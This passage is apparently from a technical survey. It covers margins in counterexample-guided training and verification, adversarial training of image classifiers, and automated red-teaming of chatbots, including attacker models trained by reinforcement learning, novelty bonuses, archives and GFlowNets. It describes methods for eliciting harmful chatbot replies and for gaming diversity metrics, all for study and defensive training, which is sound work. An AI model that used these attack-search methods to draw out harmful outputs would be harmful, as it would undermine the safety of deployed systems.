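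### Neural networks and the conditions of the argument

The input set is usually bounded. In the MNIST repairs by Boetius and colleagues, for example, it was a box with 784 sides of length 0.06, one for each pixel. Their learner used a margin of 0.0001, so if the slope's cap L were 1, each image could supply at most 600⁷⁸⁴ counterexamples. A margin therefore guarantees that repair on bounded inputs ends, with any verifier, provided that the slope has a cap and the learner never fails. But this limit is far too large to explain why actual repairs ended after so few rounds. With a margin of 0.06L, one counterexample per image would be enough, because the function could not fall below zero anywhere else in the box.

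A cap on the slope is harder to get. For a ReLU network, L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, which are the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 3 allow a slope of up to 59,049, and ordinary training doesn't keep this product small. The learner can also meet a margin just by scaling up the last layer's weights, which raises the output and the slope together and leaves the boundary where it was.

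A margin therefore matters only relative to the slope. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical upper bounds on how often a network fails under attack on images it has not seen, and the same ratio appears there. In these bounds, doubling the margin on the training images has no benefit if the product of the spectral norms also doubles.

The learner must also be able to meet the margin at every stored point. A valid model can exist even when no model has the required margin. If θ could not exceed 1.05 in the one-parameter model, θ = 1 would be valid, but a margin of 0.1 would require θ to be at least 1.1 once the list contained x = 1. The loop would then fail on a solvable problem. Adversarial training fails this condition for a different reason, because it keeps no list and old violations can come back. For chatbots, the argument lacks a more basic requirement, a distance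 between questions under which the judge's rating changes slowly.

Developers often use margins to compensate for a learner that doesn't fully meet its training target. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network to separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Their training loss has four conditions, each with an adjustable margin that makes it stricter. The loss doesn't always reach zero, but a network that misses the stricter conditions may still meet the real ones. They don't prove a limit on the number of rounds, and their loop runs until the verifier accepts or someone stops it.

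### The perceptron bound

The classical result on margins and convergence has no exponential term. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, sorts points into two classes by the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. Each point x has a label y of +1 or −1, and w starts at zero. Whenever the perceptron misclassifies a point, it replaces w with w + yx. The misclassified point is a counterexample, and the perceptron uses it once without storing it.

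Suppose no point is further than R from the origin, and some unit vector u separates the classes with y(u·x) ≥ γ for every point. Then γ is the boundary distance of the closest point under that separator. Albert Novikoff's 1962 proof compares two quantities after k mistakes:

1. Each mistake raises w·u by at least γ, so w·u ≥ kγ.
2. Each mistake raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the term 2y(w·x) in the expansion is zero or negative when the point is misclassified. So ‖w‖ ≤ R√k.
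3. Since w·u can't exceed ‖w‖, it follows that kγ ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many coordinates the points have and whatever order the searcher returns them in. With γ = 0.01, the limit is 10,000.

This γ is a property of the data, and the learner doesn't need to know it. Suppose the learner also demands a margin during training, updating on correct points whose y(w·x) is at most b. The second step then allows an increase of R² + 2b per update, and the limit becomes (R² + 2b)/γ². For b = 0.5, the limit doubles from 100 to 200. Requiring a margin shortens the loop when the searcher returns only true violations, but can lengthen it when the searcher also returns correct points that miss the margin.

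The proof works only if the score is linear in the weights, because then every correction moves w partly in the direction of u. A network with several trained layers has no such fixed direction, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### Slack for a verifier that checks a grid

A margin can also make a model easier to verify. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) studies a loop that learns contraction metrics. Under such a metric, the distance between neighbouring states of a physical system shrinks at a guaranteed rate. With the same sign convention as the rest of the loop, the satisfaction function must be zero or more at every state in a box.

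The verifier evaluates this function only on a grid. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, the function's value at any state is at most Lτ below its value at the nearest grid point. The verifier therefore accepts a metric only if the function is at least Lτ at every grid point. It never accepts an invalid metric, but it can reject a valid one if the *slack*, the function's lowest value over the whole box, is too small.

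For a box that runs from −B to B in each of n dimensions, Preciado shows that a metric with slack s passes if each axis has at least

1 + B√n × L/s

grid points. The whole grid has that number to the power n. With B = 1 and L = 1, the formula gives these sizes:

| Slack | Grid in 2 dimensions | Grid in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 per axis, 256 points | 33 per axis, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ points |
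| 0.05 | 30 per axis, 900 points | 65 per axis, 1.3 × 10¹⁸ points |

At a billion points per second, the two larger grids would take about 18 days and 43 years to check. A learner that doubles the slack saves a trivial amount of work in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions it can make an otherwise impossible check possible.

Preciado also proves a result similar to the argument about distances between counterexamples. Suppose the learner always reaches a margin of at least Lτ at the stored points, where L is the largest value any proposal can have. Then every rejection adds a new grid point to the list, so the loop ends, at the latest, when the list contains the whole grid. Preciado notes that this limit can be enormous and doesn't predict practical training time.

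A fixed training margin below Lτ can leave a valid metric unproved. Suppose the learner trains to a margin of 0.05 and the verifier requires 0.08. A metric whose function is at least 0.06 everywhere has zero training loss at any point the verifier could return. If its function is below 0.08 at some grid point, the verifier rejects it and returns points that are not violations. Training on those points doesn't change the metric, so the verifier checks the same one again.

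Preciado tested the obvious remedy, coupling the margin to the verifier, by setting each new training margin to at least 1.3 times the current Lτ. The test ran each setting from 20 starting points on a two-dimensional system. A run counted as diverged if it ended without a proof after the bound on L had grown more than a hundredfold.

| Grid | Training margin | Proved | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
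| 121 × 121 | Fixed at 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 × 121 | Coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | Fixed at 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2001 × 2001 | Coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |

On the coarse grid, coupling replaced one failure with another. The learner met each larger margin by making the metric vary more steeply, which raised L and therefore the next margin. In one run the bound on L grew by a factor of 9.9 million. Limiting the size of the parameters didn't stop any of the 20 coarse-grid runs from diverging.

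The fixed margin of 0.05 was already enough because the grid was fine. The metrics proved on that grid in the coupled runs had bounds on L between 3.8 and 27, so the verifier needed a slack of at most 0.038. On the coarse grid, the same bounds would have required a slack between 0.09 and 0.63. Coupling repairs a real fault, but in the matched runs it gave no advantage over a fixed margin that was large enough from the start.

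When a loop stalls like this, a more thorough check may help more than further training. In another experiment, Preciado trained small neural metrics for a model of two connected power generators. On a medium-sized region, the verifier proved none of the 20 metrics from the counterexample loop. With about eight times the computing budget and no further training, it proved two of them. Under the original budget, it proved no more metrics from the loop than from training on a fixed random sample, so the counterexamples brought no measurable benefit there.

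Slack is also useful after the loop ends, because a proof about a model of a system carries over to the real system if the slack is larger than the effect of the modelling errors. In one of Preciado's examples, the equations were fitted to measured trajectories and the metric had a slack of 0.005. The bound on the fitting errors left only 0.00026 of it. With slightly less slack, the metric would still have been valid for the fitted equations but not guaranteed to be valid for the real ones.

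### Boundary distance as the margin

If a classifier's satisfaction function equals m at an image and its slope is at most L, the image is at least m/L from the boundary. Adversarial training targets this distance directly, rather than the output margin m, by training the classifier to keep the same label under any allowed change of size up to ε. It usually uses the same ε for every image, although some images lie much closer to another class than others.

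*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves that the effect of a training step that lowers the worst-case loss depends on how ε compares with an image's current distance from the decision boundary. When the two are equal, the step increases the distance. When ε is smaller, the step increases a lower bound on the distance. When ε is larger, the step increases only an upper bound, and the boundary may even move closer.

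For example, suppose an image can change in only one direction, its boundary distance is 2 and ε is 8. Let the loss after a change of size t be t − 2, where a positive value means a wrong label. The worst loss is 6, at t = 8. If a training step changes the loss to 5(t − 1)/7, the worst loss falls to 5, but the label now changes at t = 1, so the image is easier to attack.

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, looks for the right size of change for each image:

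1. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on it as it is.
2. Otherwise, use projected gradient descent to find a harmful direction, and search along it for the point where the label changes.
3. If that point is closer than a chosen limit, train on the image at that point.

Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, lowering the loss at the nearest such point increases the distance to the boundary. In practice the search only approximates this point. They also had to add the ordinary loss on unaltered images, because without it the loss became so flat around each image that the search worked poorly.

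"MMA Training: Direct Input Space Margin Maximization through Adversarial Training" tracks 500 CIFAR10 training images through training and measures each image's distance to the decision boundary as the overall length of the change needed to reach it. At the end of standard adversarial training, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% for MMA. Standard adversarial training had pushed the boundary further from images that were already safe and made little progress on the difficult ones.

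With a separate limit on each pixel, their CIFAR10 networks had the following accuracy:

| Training | Unaltered images | Changes up to 8/255 | Changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Standard, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Standard, ε rising slowly to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
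| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

MMA is much less sensitive to its setting. With a limit of 32/255, which no network could meet for most images, a network trained with MMA still classified unaltered images about as well as one given standard training at 8/255.

The MMA network proved less robust under stronger tests. *AutoAttack*, a set of four different attacks, counts an image as safe only if all four fail. The paper that introduced it, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), lists 41.44% for the MMA network on CIFAR10 at 8/255, down from the reported 47.18%. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell less, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which made it the more robust of the two. An attack on the usual training loss would not have revealed this, since it left MMA at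 50.12%. On MNIST, MMA was still more robust, with 91.40% against 88.50%. Using a separate distance for each image may still be a sound idea, but on CIFAR10 it didn't produce a more robust network at the usual limit.

### Giving more weight to images near the boundary

Another approach keeps the usual search but changes how much each image counts. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) observes that even large networks have trouble fitting altered images. It argues that if capacity is scarce, training should give more weight to images near the decision boundary, where its exact position matters most.

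The method, GAIRAT, estimates boundary distance by the number κ of search steps, out of K, for which the network still gets the image right. It then multiplies the loss on the altered image by the weight

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

and rescales the weights within each batch. With K = 10 and λ = −1, an image that the network already gets wrong has a weight of almost 1. One that holds out for five steps has a weight of 0.12, and one that survives all ten has a weight of about 0.000006. Training practically ignores the safest images.

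On CIFAR10, GAIRAT reached 53.76% accuracy under a 20-step attack, seven points more than standard adversarial training, with about one point less accuracy on unaltered images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's scores by ten before computing the attack's loss. This changes the slopes that the attack follows but not which class has the highest score. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%, and to 43.27% with more steps and restarts. Both figures are below 46.08%, the worst result in any of their tests for the network trained with standard adversarial training.

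The same rescaling weakened attacks on the standard network, so it doesn't improve attacks in general. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that the uneven weights had caused gradient masking. Running the original attack for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's score, so running the same attack for longer could not replace changing it.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, also tested MAIL, which weights each example by the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of its closest rival. They found that both methods gained robustness against the standard gradient attacks but lost it against stronger ones such as C&W and AutoAttack. They also criticise κ as a measure of distance because it takes only a few values and depends on where the search starts. Their own weights combine the network's confidence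 in the unaltered image with how far an attack shifts its prediction, and they report consistent gains over both earlier methods.

Estimates of boundary distance can be misleading even when training uses them directly. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (*Does simple trump complex?*, 2025) tested a loss that estimates the distance as the gap between the top two class scores divided by the slope of that gap at the image. The best version scored 49.26% against a gradient attack but only 0.13% against AutoAttack. A likely reason is that training can make the slope at the image misleading without moving the boundary farther away.

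DyART, a more elaborate method, searches for a boundary point and computes how the distance to it changes with the weights. It scored 33.52% and 33.24% on the same two tests, so its robustness was real. Adding only the more accurate distance estimate to the simpler loss didn't help, and Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART does better because of how it computes the weights' effect on the distance.

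### What too much margin costs

Too much margin can do far more harm to a classifier than the slight overshoot in the one-parameter model. DyART's robust network labelled 72.81% of unaltered test images correctly, while the same architecture with ordinary training labelled 89.24% correctly. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points and did not improve accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. The collapse at 24/255 was mostly a failure of training rather than an effect of robustness, since gradually raising ε brought accuracy on unaltered images back to 58%.

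If two images from different classes differ by at most 20/255 in any pixel, the image halfway between them is within 10/255 of both. No classifier can then protect both against changes of 16/255. Such pairs may be rare, because other researchers have found that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated. Limited network capacity could also explain why a large margin is hard to achieve. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that when the allowed change per pixel (ε) was 16/255, a network that easily fits ordinary images had trouble fitting even the unaltered training images.

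Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, present evidence that ordinary training increases the smallest margin, which helps accuracy, but shrinks the average margin, which hurts robustness. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), adversarial training pushes the boundary further along the directions of attack than robustness requires, which may be why accuracy on unaltered images falls. The excess grows with ε and is worst for images near the boundary, whose altered versions end up among ordinary images of another class.

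Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Robust Alignment*. They trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR10 images altered by up to ε = 8/255, and picked out the images whose classification an attack could flip with changes of less than 0.8/255. When they limited the training changes for these images to 0.8/255, robustness stayed almost the same and accuracy on unaltered images improved. When they instead weakened the changes for all the other images, the network became much less robust.

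The images closest to that network's boundary contributed almost nothing to robustness, and requiring the full margin on them reduced accuracy. This contradicts the reasoning behind GAIRAT, at least for that network, but fits the results of friendly adversarial training, which also uses milder changes for images that are easy to flip. The full margin suits images far enough from the boundary to meet it. A developer can identify the others with a short, weak attack before choosing a margin for each.

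## Diversity among counterexamples

Severity, margin and boundary distance each describe a single counterexample, but most training loops correct a model on a batch of them. A thousand severe failures may be little more useful than one if they are all versions of the same failure.

### Different inputs, different failures, different updates

Diversity can mean distance between inputs, such as how few words two prompts share. It can also mean coverage, the number of failure types in a batch, or how differently each counterexample would change the model's parameters.

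Differences in wording don't always match differences in the underlying failure. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues attacked gave offensive replies to questions about being invisible. "What would you do if you were invisible?" and "Suppose nobody could spot you for a day. How would you spend it?" share few words but trigger the same failure. Training the chatbot to answer one of them politely would probably fix the other too. "Tell me a joke about my dentist" and "Tell me a joke about my religion" differ by one word but may need separate corrections.

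Counterexamples that look different can produce the same update. For each misclassified point x with label y, the perceptron adds yx to its weights. The point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (−1, 0) with label −1 differ in both position and class, but correcting either one adds (1, 0).

For a network, let gᵢ be the slope of the loss at counterexample i with respect to the parameters. A small training step of size η on counterexample i changes the loss at counterexample j by about

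−η gᵢ·gⱼ

If the product gᵢ·gⱼ is large and positive, fixing i also largely fixes j, so j adds little to the batch. If it is near zero, the batch needs both. If it is negative, fixing one makes the other worse, as with the two tied image changes in the discussion of Danskin's theorem. Computing these products requires the target's gradients for every prompt, and red-teaming experiments usually measure the prompts instead.

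### Measures of diversity and how to game them

| Measure | Formula | How to improve the score without finding new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower means more diverse) | Average over i of BLEU(xᵢ, all other prompts) | Use synonyms or add random words |
| Mean cosine distance | Average over pairs of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) | Write shorter prompts, or switch between two unrelated topics |
| Categorical distance | 1 − Σ pₖ² | Repeat one stock question per category |
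| Entropy over categories | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | The same |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ) | Add gibberish that resembles nothing else |

BLEU measures overlap in wording. The vector eᵢ is an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The share of prompts in category k is pₖ. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, uses the eigenvalues λₖ of the table of similarities between prompts after each entry is divided by the number of prompts. For ten prompts, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they are completely dissimilar.

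Varied wording does not guarantee broad coverage. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared several collections of harmful requests, three of which had the same Self-BLEU of 0.04, a low score that indicates little overlap in wording. When a language model sorted the requests into 100 categories of intent, the entropies for these three were 5.51, 5.56 and 6.21 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 46, 47 and 74 categories.

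The cosine distance between embeddings of attacks depends on the attacks' length. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that an untrained attacker's shortest attacks were on average 0.24 to 0.26 apart and its longest 0.20 to 0.21. Embeddings also reflect both the attack method and the harmful request, as *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out, so the same method applied to two requests can look like two different attacks.

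In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that some searchers scored well on cosine distance even though most of their prompts belonged to a single category. They therefore proposed categorical distance, which for a large batch is the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. Their classifier has 11 categories, so the highest possible value is 0.91, and an even split between two categories gives 0.5. The measure also depends on the classifier being right, and one prompt they present as evidence of diversity is a harmless question about how doctors treat tetanus.

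### Why the search narrows

Suppose a searcher has three prompts that draw bad replies with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its average reward is 0.8 if it uses them equally often and 0.9 if it uses only the first. The average reward is linear in how often the searcher uses each prompt, so the best policy is to use only the top prompt, even if it is only slightly better than the others.

Many systems add a penalty for straying too far from an ordinary language model. The best searcher then writes prompt x with probability proportional to

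p_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

where p_ref(x) is the ordinary model's probability of writing x, R(x) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a prompt with reward 0.9 comes up 2.7 times as often as an equally natural one with reward 0.8. With β = 0.01, it comes up about 22,000 times as often.

The search can narrow even if all successes earn the same reward, because the searcher learns only from prompts it has already written. Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request, and a judge gave each one a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then strengthened or weakened each attack in proportion to

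A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If one attack out of 16 succeeds, its advantage A is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. The next batch therefore contains more attacks like the one that succeeded, and more of its successes are of the same kind. The formula does not depend on whether the successes resemble one another.

Tava ran this training three times and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between attacks on the same request. At the final checks, the attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Their first attempts succeeded on 58% to 85% of the requests, up from 4% or less. Attacks framed as fiction or a hypothetical case rose from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

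The attacks also grew longer, which lowers cosine distance by itself. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity was still 68% to 72% of its starting level, so length explained only part of the drop. In two of the runs, diversity first rose, in one case to 66% above its starting level, so a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite conclusion.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. Among the attackers they trained, the more successful ones also produced more diverse successful attacks. Training raised their best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new goals.

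The two results are compatible. In Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those of the best trained attackers, so training narrowed the search there too. Their finding comes from comparing a handful of trained attackers with one another, each from a single run.

Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker also had less opportunity to collapse, because each instruction it received named a goal, a specific example of that goal and a way to disguise the request. The researchers chose the goals, and another model wrote the examples and disguises. Tava's instructions, by contrast, deliberately left the choice of strategy to the attacker. Supplying variety through the instructions may be a simple way to preserve it, but Padmakumar and colleagues didn't train a target on the attacks, so their result doesn't show whether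 this variety leads to a safer model.

### Novelty bonuses and archives

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those the attacker has already written:

total reward = R(x) + λ × novelty(x)

Novelty can be measured as the cosine distance from earlier prompts, and λ sets the weight of the novelty bonus. As similar prompts accumulate, another one earns a smaller bonus, which pushes the searcher toward different prompts. But the bonus also rewards rephrasing when it increases the measured distance, and it can make training unstable. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed reference set. In one setting, diversity and success on new goals both improved. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

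Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, uses an archive instead. The archive is a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and each cell holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt from the archive and choose a target cell.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's type of harm and style.
3. Have a judge compare the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, and keep the prompt with the worse reply.

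A very effective attack can only replace the prompt in its own cell, so it can't displace prompts in other cells. But the search covers only the harms and styles that someone listed in advance. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that methods of this type also produce prompts close in meaning to the ones they start from. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) add in *Stable-GFlowNet* that these methods often have difficulty finding highly toxic attacks, because the rewriting model never learns from its successes.

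Samvelyan and colleagues trained a target model on their archives of attack prompts. Attacks from the same method succeeded more than 90% of the time before training, and fewer than 1% of held-out attacks succeeded afterward. A new search against the trained model was also much less successful than the first. This shows that the prompts were useful for training, but the experiment compared the model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much a narrower set of equally severe prompts would have achieved.

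### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, has a different aim. It should write each prompt with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The three prompts with rewards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would then come up 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2% of the time. Training minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where π(x) is the searcher's probability of writing x. If this is zero for every x, then π(x) = R(x)/Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the searcher has to learn Z as well, and a poor estimate can make it collapse onto a few prompts after all.

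Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

The normalizing constant Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. If the expression is zero for every pair, the policy π is still proportional to the reward R. The method ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to gibberish, which toxicity classifiers sometimes rate as mildly harmful. The method found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the standard GFlowNet, with a success rate of 92%.

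Even a perfect GFlowNet spreads its samples over prompts rather than over types of failure. If one failure has 1,000 phrasings, another has 10, and all of them earn the same reward, about 99% of the samples will show the first failure. This may help explain why Yun and colleagues' GFlowNet examples are nearly all variations on how to find out where someone lives.

### Retraining the target so that old failures stop paying

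Yun and colleagues change what the searcher is searching. Active Attacks works in rounds:

1. Train the attacker against the current target and save every prompt that draws a harmful reply.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the saved prompts.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights, clear the examples it learns from, and start again.

Once the target refuses the easy attacks, those attacks earn no reward, so the attacker has to find harder ones. The reset keeps the attacker from returning to its earlier attack patterns. In the experiments, diversity levelled off after about five rounds, and the retraining added only 6% to the running time.

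They also tested how useful each method's attacks were for training. For each method, they fine-tuned four small chatbots to refuse 1,024 of its prompts and then attacked them with prompts from every method. The table gives the average share of attacks that the chatbots withstood.

| Source of training prompts | Attacks with a novelty bonus | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
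| Reward for success only | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| Success plus novelty bonus | 100.0% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The most informative figures are for attacks from a method that did not supply the training prompts. Against those attacks, the novelty bonus did little for the trained model. It raised resistance to Active Attacks by 6.5 points and lowered resistance to GFlowNet attacks by 2, and both changes are within the variation between runs. Training on GFlowNet prompts protected the model against Active Attacks much better than training on prompts found with or without the bonus. Training on prompts from Active Attacks protected it against every attack in the table.

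Yun and colleagues describe the advantage of Active Attacks over the plain GFlowNet as more than 400-fold. On one of the chatbots, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded after training on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded after training on Active Attacks prompts. This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the 0.07%, so the 28-point average gap in the table is a better guide to the benefit.

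The trained chatbot they checked did about as well as before on six standard tests of general ability. Those tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless questions, which matters because harmless questions, such as one about tetanus, can end up among the attacks.

Retraining the target doesn't always keep a search diverse. Tava retrained the defender in every round, and diversity still fell. The old attacks kept working, since the typical success rate against the *current* defender rose from 4% to 40% over training. Each round trained the defender on at most 64 successful attacks, and the attacker continued from its previous weights. Either of these differences from Active Attacks could explain the result, but neither experiment tested them separately. In *TriPlay-RL*, by contrast, stopping the joint retraining cut a diversity score from 0.588 to 0.156, while dropping a penalty for repetition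 only reduced it to 0.514.

### Which differences help the trained model

The methods in the table differ in both the severity and the diversity of their attacks. Wu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of diversity by varying one aspect of the training prompts at a time and fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model on each version.

To test the effect of varied wording, researchers made two less varied sets of 3,000 harmful requests. A language model rewrote the requests in one set with simpler vocabulary, and the other set contained the requests with the most similar wording. Averaged over seven tests, attacks drew an extremely harmful reply 27% of the time before training, 19% after training on either of these sets, and 12% after training on requests with their original, more varied wording.

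Varied wording therefore seems to help, even though two phrasings of the invisibility question need only one fix. This may be because a model trained on a single phrasing learns to refuse that phrasing and little else. But the experiment may not have fully isolated the effect of wording, because requests with similar wording probably also cover fewer topics, and rewriting a request in simpler words can make it milder.

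As one would expect, a model trained on two of 14 types of harm was somewhat safer on those two than a model trained on all 14, and less safe on the others.

Varying the methods of disguising a request made the largest difference. Training on one method reduced average attack success from 37% to 24% or 20%, depending on the method, while training on a mixture of six reduced it to 10%. However, the mixed set included only disguised requests that had already worked on the model being trained, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single-method sets. Some of the gain may therefore come from using attacks that were real counterexamples for that model.

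*CHASE* (2026) describes a similar comparison. Two defenders were trained the same way, one on attacks discovered by a reinforcement-learning attacker and the other on attacks from a single existing method. The first reduced attack success by an average of 43.2% and the second by 28.6%, and the gap was widest for attacks least like that single method. *CHASE* attributes the difference to how its attacker finds attacks, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that a varied set of attacks protects better than a narrow one, whatever its source.

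### Parallel searches in procedural scenes

Computer graphics makes it possible to search a much wider range of images than small changes to existing photographs allow. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, use programs that turn a list of numbers into a picture and its correct label. The numbers control things like lighting, layout, shape and pose. If u is a list of d such numbers, each between 0 and 1, the aim is to reduce the worst-case error

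W(θ) = max over u in [0, 1]ᵈ of ℓ(θ, u)

where ℓ(θ, u) is the model's error on the scene that u describes.

Their training method, Simple-PAT, runs 16 searches at once while the model trains. Each search keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings and moves it towards scenes with high error. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw 14 scenes from each search and another 32 uniformly at random, for a batch of 256.
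2. Run the model on the whole batch and use the errors to update the searches.
3. Train the model on the same batch.

The method uses the same images for searching and training, so it trains about as fast as training on random scenes. Every batch also includes random scenes, so each one contains ordinary cases.

Several searches may converge on the same failure, and a search may get stuck where the error is no longer high. Every 40 steps, Simple-PAT therefore restarts the four searches with the lowest scores, where

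score = error + separation

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The error term is based on the worst scene in the search's latest sample, and the separation term is based on the distance from the search's centre to the centre of the nearest other search. A search can survive by finding severe failures or by exploring a region that no other search covers, and searches that do both are the most likely to survive.

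Nugent and Deng compared this with uniform training, which uses only random scenes, and with two methods that draw random scenes but give more weight to those with high error. One, CVaR, trains only on the worst 13 scenes in each batch of 256. The other, tilted training, gives every scene a weight that grows exponentially with its error. To find each model's worst case, they ran six search algorithms with a million scenes each, then tested the model on the worst scenes found for all the other models.

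| Task | Settings per scene | Uniform training | Better of the two weighting methods | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a surface, error in degrees | 25 | 43.4 | 37.4 | 27 |
| Finding a chair in a simple room, loss | 13 | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 |
| Finding chairs in a crowded room, loss | 69 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.87 |
| Human pose, error in millimetres | 49 | 742 | 691 | 389 |

Across the four tasks, the worst error was on average (geometric mean) 2.11 times lower than with uniform training and 1.75 times lower than with each task's strongest alternative. Error on typical scenes rose slightly. On the pose task, the median error rose from 16 to 27 millimetres, while the worst error fell by 35 centimetres.

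The results varied between runs. On the surface task, one of the first five Simple-PAT models had a worst error of 44.3 degrees, about as bad as uniform training, and Simple-PAT's advantage over three of the four alternatives was not statistically significant. Nugent and Deng then trained 15 more models. The average advantage stayed about the same and was now significant, but two of the 15 had worst errors above 40 degrees. The other Simple-PAT models averaged 15.7 degrees of error on the scenes where those two did worst, so the scenes were solvable, and the searches in the two failed runs had probably missed them.

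The experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of severity. Nugent and Deng did not train a version without the separation term or with a single search. The closest comparison is with CVaR, which also concentrates on severe failures but picks them from random scenes. Simple-PAT did better on every task, but it differs from CVaR both in searching for severe scenes and in keeping its searches apart. On the surface task, it drew scenes from the most heavily sampled 1% of regions 40 times as often as uniform training, so much of its benefit could come from extra practice on rare, difficult scenes.

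Parallel searches also depend on the program representing scenes so that nearby settings produce scenes of similar difficulty. In early versions, changing an object's position or shape also gave it a seemingly random new colour, so a small change in the settings could change the picture abruptly. With the early version of the simple room, Simple-PAT was no better than tilted training.

### Several kinds of change to one image

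In ordinary adversarial training, counterexamples all come from one set of allowed changes, such as changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel. An attacker could instead make a large change to a few pixels. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies two ways to train against several kinds of change at once. One trains on whichever kind causes the highest loss for each image, and the other averages the loss over all kinds. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the resulting networks were less robust to each kind of change than networks trained on that kind alone.

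They also proved that some of this loss can be unavoidable. A simple version of their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature always equals the class, and a hundred weak, noisy features average 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1.

- The first attack can change every feature by up to 0.2. It can take an input from class +1 and shift the average of the weak features to −0.1, while the strong feature stays at 1.
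- The second attack can change the features by a total of 2. It can take an input from class −1 and move the strong feature to 1, while the weak features still average −0.1.

The two attacks turn inputs from opposite classes into exactly the same kind of input, so a classifier that labels one correctly must get the other wrong. The mirror-image attacks create the same conflict for the remaining inputs. If both classes are equally common, no classifier can withstand both attacks on more than half the inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the first attack completely, and one that uses only the weak features nearly always withstands the second if the noise is small. Adding a second kind of counterexample thus makes the training problem harder, and no amount of searching can fix this.

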